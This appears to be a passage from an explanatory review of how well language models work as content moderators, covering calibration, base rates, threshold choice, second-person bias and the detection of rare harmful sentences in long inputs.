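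A correction called temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant chosen with labelled examples. With a constant of 3, a probability of 99% becomes about 82%. In Hu's tests, this cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It did not change the labels or the order of the texts, so an overconfident model can still provide a usable ranking. When Hu set aside each model's least confident answers for human review, the error rate on the rest fell for every model, though by different amounts.

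A well-calibrated model can still be a poor detector. OLMo was better calibrated than the four other small open models in the table but missed more than half of the harmful items. The probabilities apply to a test set that is half harmful, so a platform has to correct them for its own base rate, as it would for the equal priors assumed in the 2022 experiment. If one post in a thousand is harmful, a calibrated 99% on the balanced set becomes about 9%.

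Other studies give reasons to doubt the ranking itself. *Unveiling the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Detecting Offensive Language* (2025) finds that models are often overconfident on texts that human annotators disagree about, the texts a platform would most want people to check. *Don't Go To Extremes* reports that models' confidence stays within a narrow range, so a small change in the threshold could affect many posts. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that several specialised moderation models make most of their predictions with 90 to 100% confidence, and that even the better ones have an average calibration error above 10%.

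Reasoning before answering can make thresholds less useful. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), reasoning improved overall accuracy, but a reasoning model still wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe texts. At a very low false-alarm rate, recall fell sharply. As the model reasoned, its probability of "unsafe" rose to near certainty even on false positives. If right and wrong flags both score close to 1, no threshold can separate them well. This is a concern for rare harms, which require a very low false-alarm rate. Hu's results are more favourable to reasoning, since a reasoning model derived from Llama-3.1-8B was better calibrated than the original and ranked its errors better. But Hu measured performance across a balanced test set, not at very low false-alarm rates.

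Yue and Vance asked Haiku, a current model, to rate comments from 0 to 100, then set the threshold so that it flagged as many comments as the crowd had labelled toxic. Even with the number of flags matched, agreement with the crowd, corrected for chance, was 0.31, which implies that the crowd had called only about 36% of the flagged comments toxic. Some of the disagreement is probably due to noisy labels, since most comments had only four raters.

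The models also remained biased towards flagging comments containing "you". When the models flagged as many comments as the crowd did, every model tested flagged harmless comments with at least four second-person words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but those that remain may still fall mostly on the same kinds of post.

### Harmful sentences in long inputs

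Harm can also be rare within a single input, such as a long discussion with a few abusive comments. To test how models handle this, Ghorbanpour and Fraser mixed harmful and harmless sentences from three datasets into numbered lists and asked models for the numbers of the harmful ones. They used Llama-3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, with four example sentences in each prompt. The lists were mainly 600 to 6,000 tokens long, or roughly 20 to 200 sentences, and 5 to 50% of each list was harmful. They repeated each setting 128 times with different sentences.

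Macro-F1 was highest when about 25% of the list was harmful. It was lower at 5 and 10%, and levelled off or fell at 50%, especially in longer lists. Precision and recall on the harmful sentences kept improving up to 50%, but the models also flagged more of the harmless ones, which lowered macro-F1. A larger share of harm raises precision even if a model's error rates stay the same, but it doesn't raise recall, so the higher recall shows that the models were better at finding harmful sentences when there were more of them.

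When Ghorbanpour and Fraser added harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed, both precision and recall fell. The models still flagged about the right number of sentences, but they often flagged harmless ones instead of harmful ones.

The position of the harmful sentences had a smaller but fairly consistent effect. In lists of 1,500 tokens with 25% harmful sentences, the models did best when the harm was in the first third and worst when it was in the last. Mistral was a partial exception, doing slightly better in the middle third on two of the datasets. The models also found explicit harm more easily than implicit harm, both in lists and when they judged sentences one at a time. In the simpler one-at-a-time test, Qwen caught 87% of explicitly offensive sentences but only 59% of implicitly offensive ones.

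Checking each sentence of a long text separately avoids these effects but increases the number of false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per sentence and independent errors, a harmless text of 200 sentences would have an 87% chance of at least one flag. On the hate and offensive language datasets, when only 5 or 10% of sentences were harmful, Llama-3 had a slightly higher macro-F1 with lists than with single sentences because it flagged fewer harmless sentences. Seeing many sentences together may help a model estimate how common the harm is.

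That could help a platform that checks posts in batches, but Ghorbanpour and Fraser didn't test harm as rare as the threats in the earlier example. Every list in their experiment contained some harm, but if one post in a thousand is a threat, about 82% of batches of 200 posts contain no threats.
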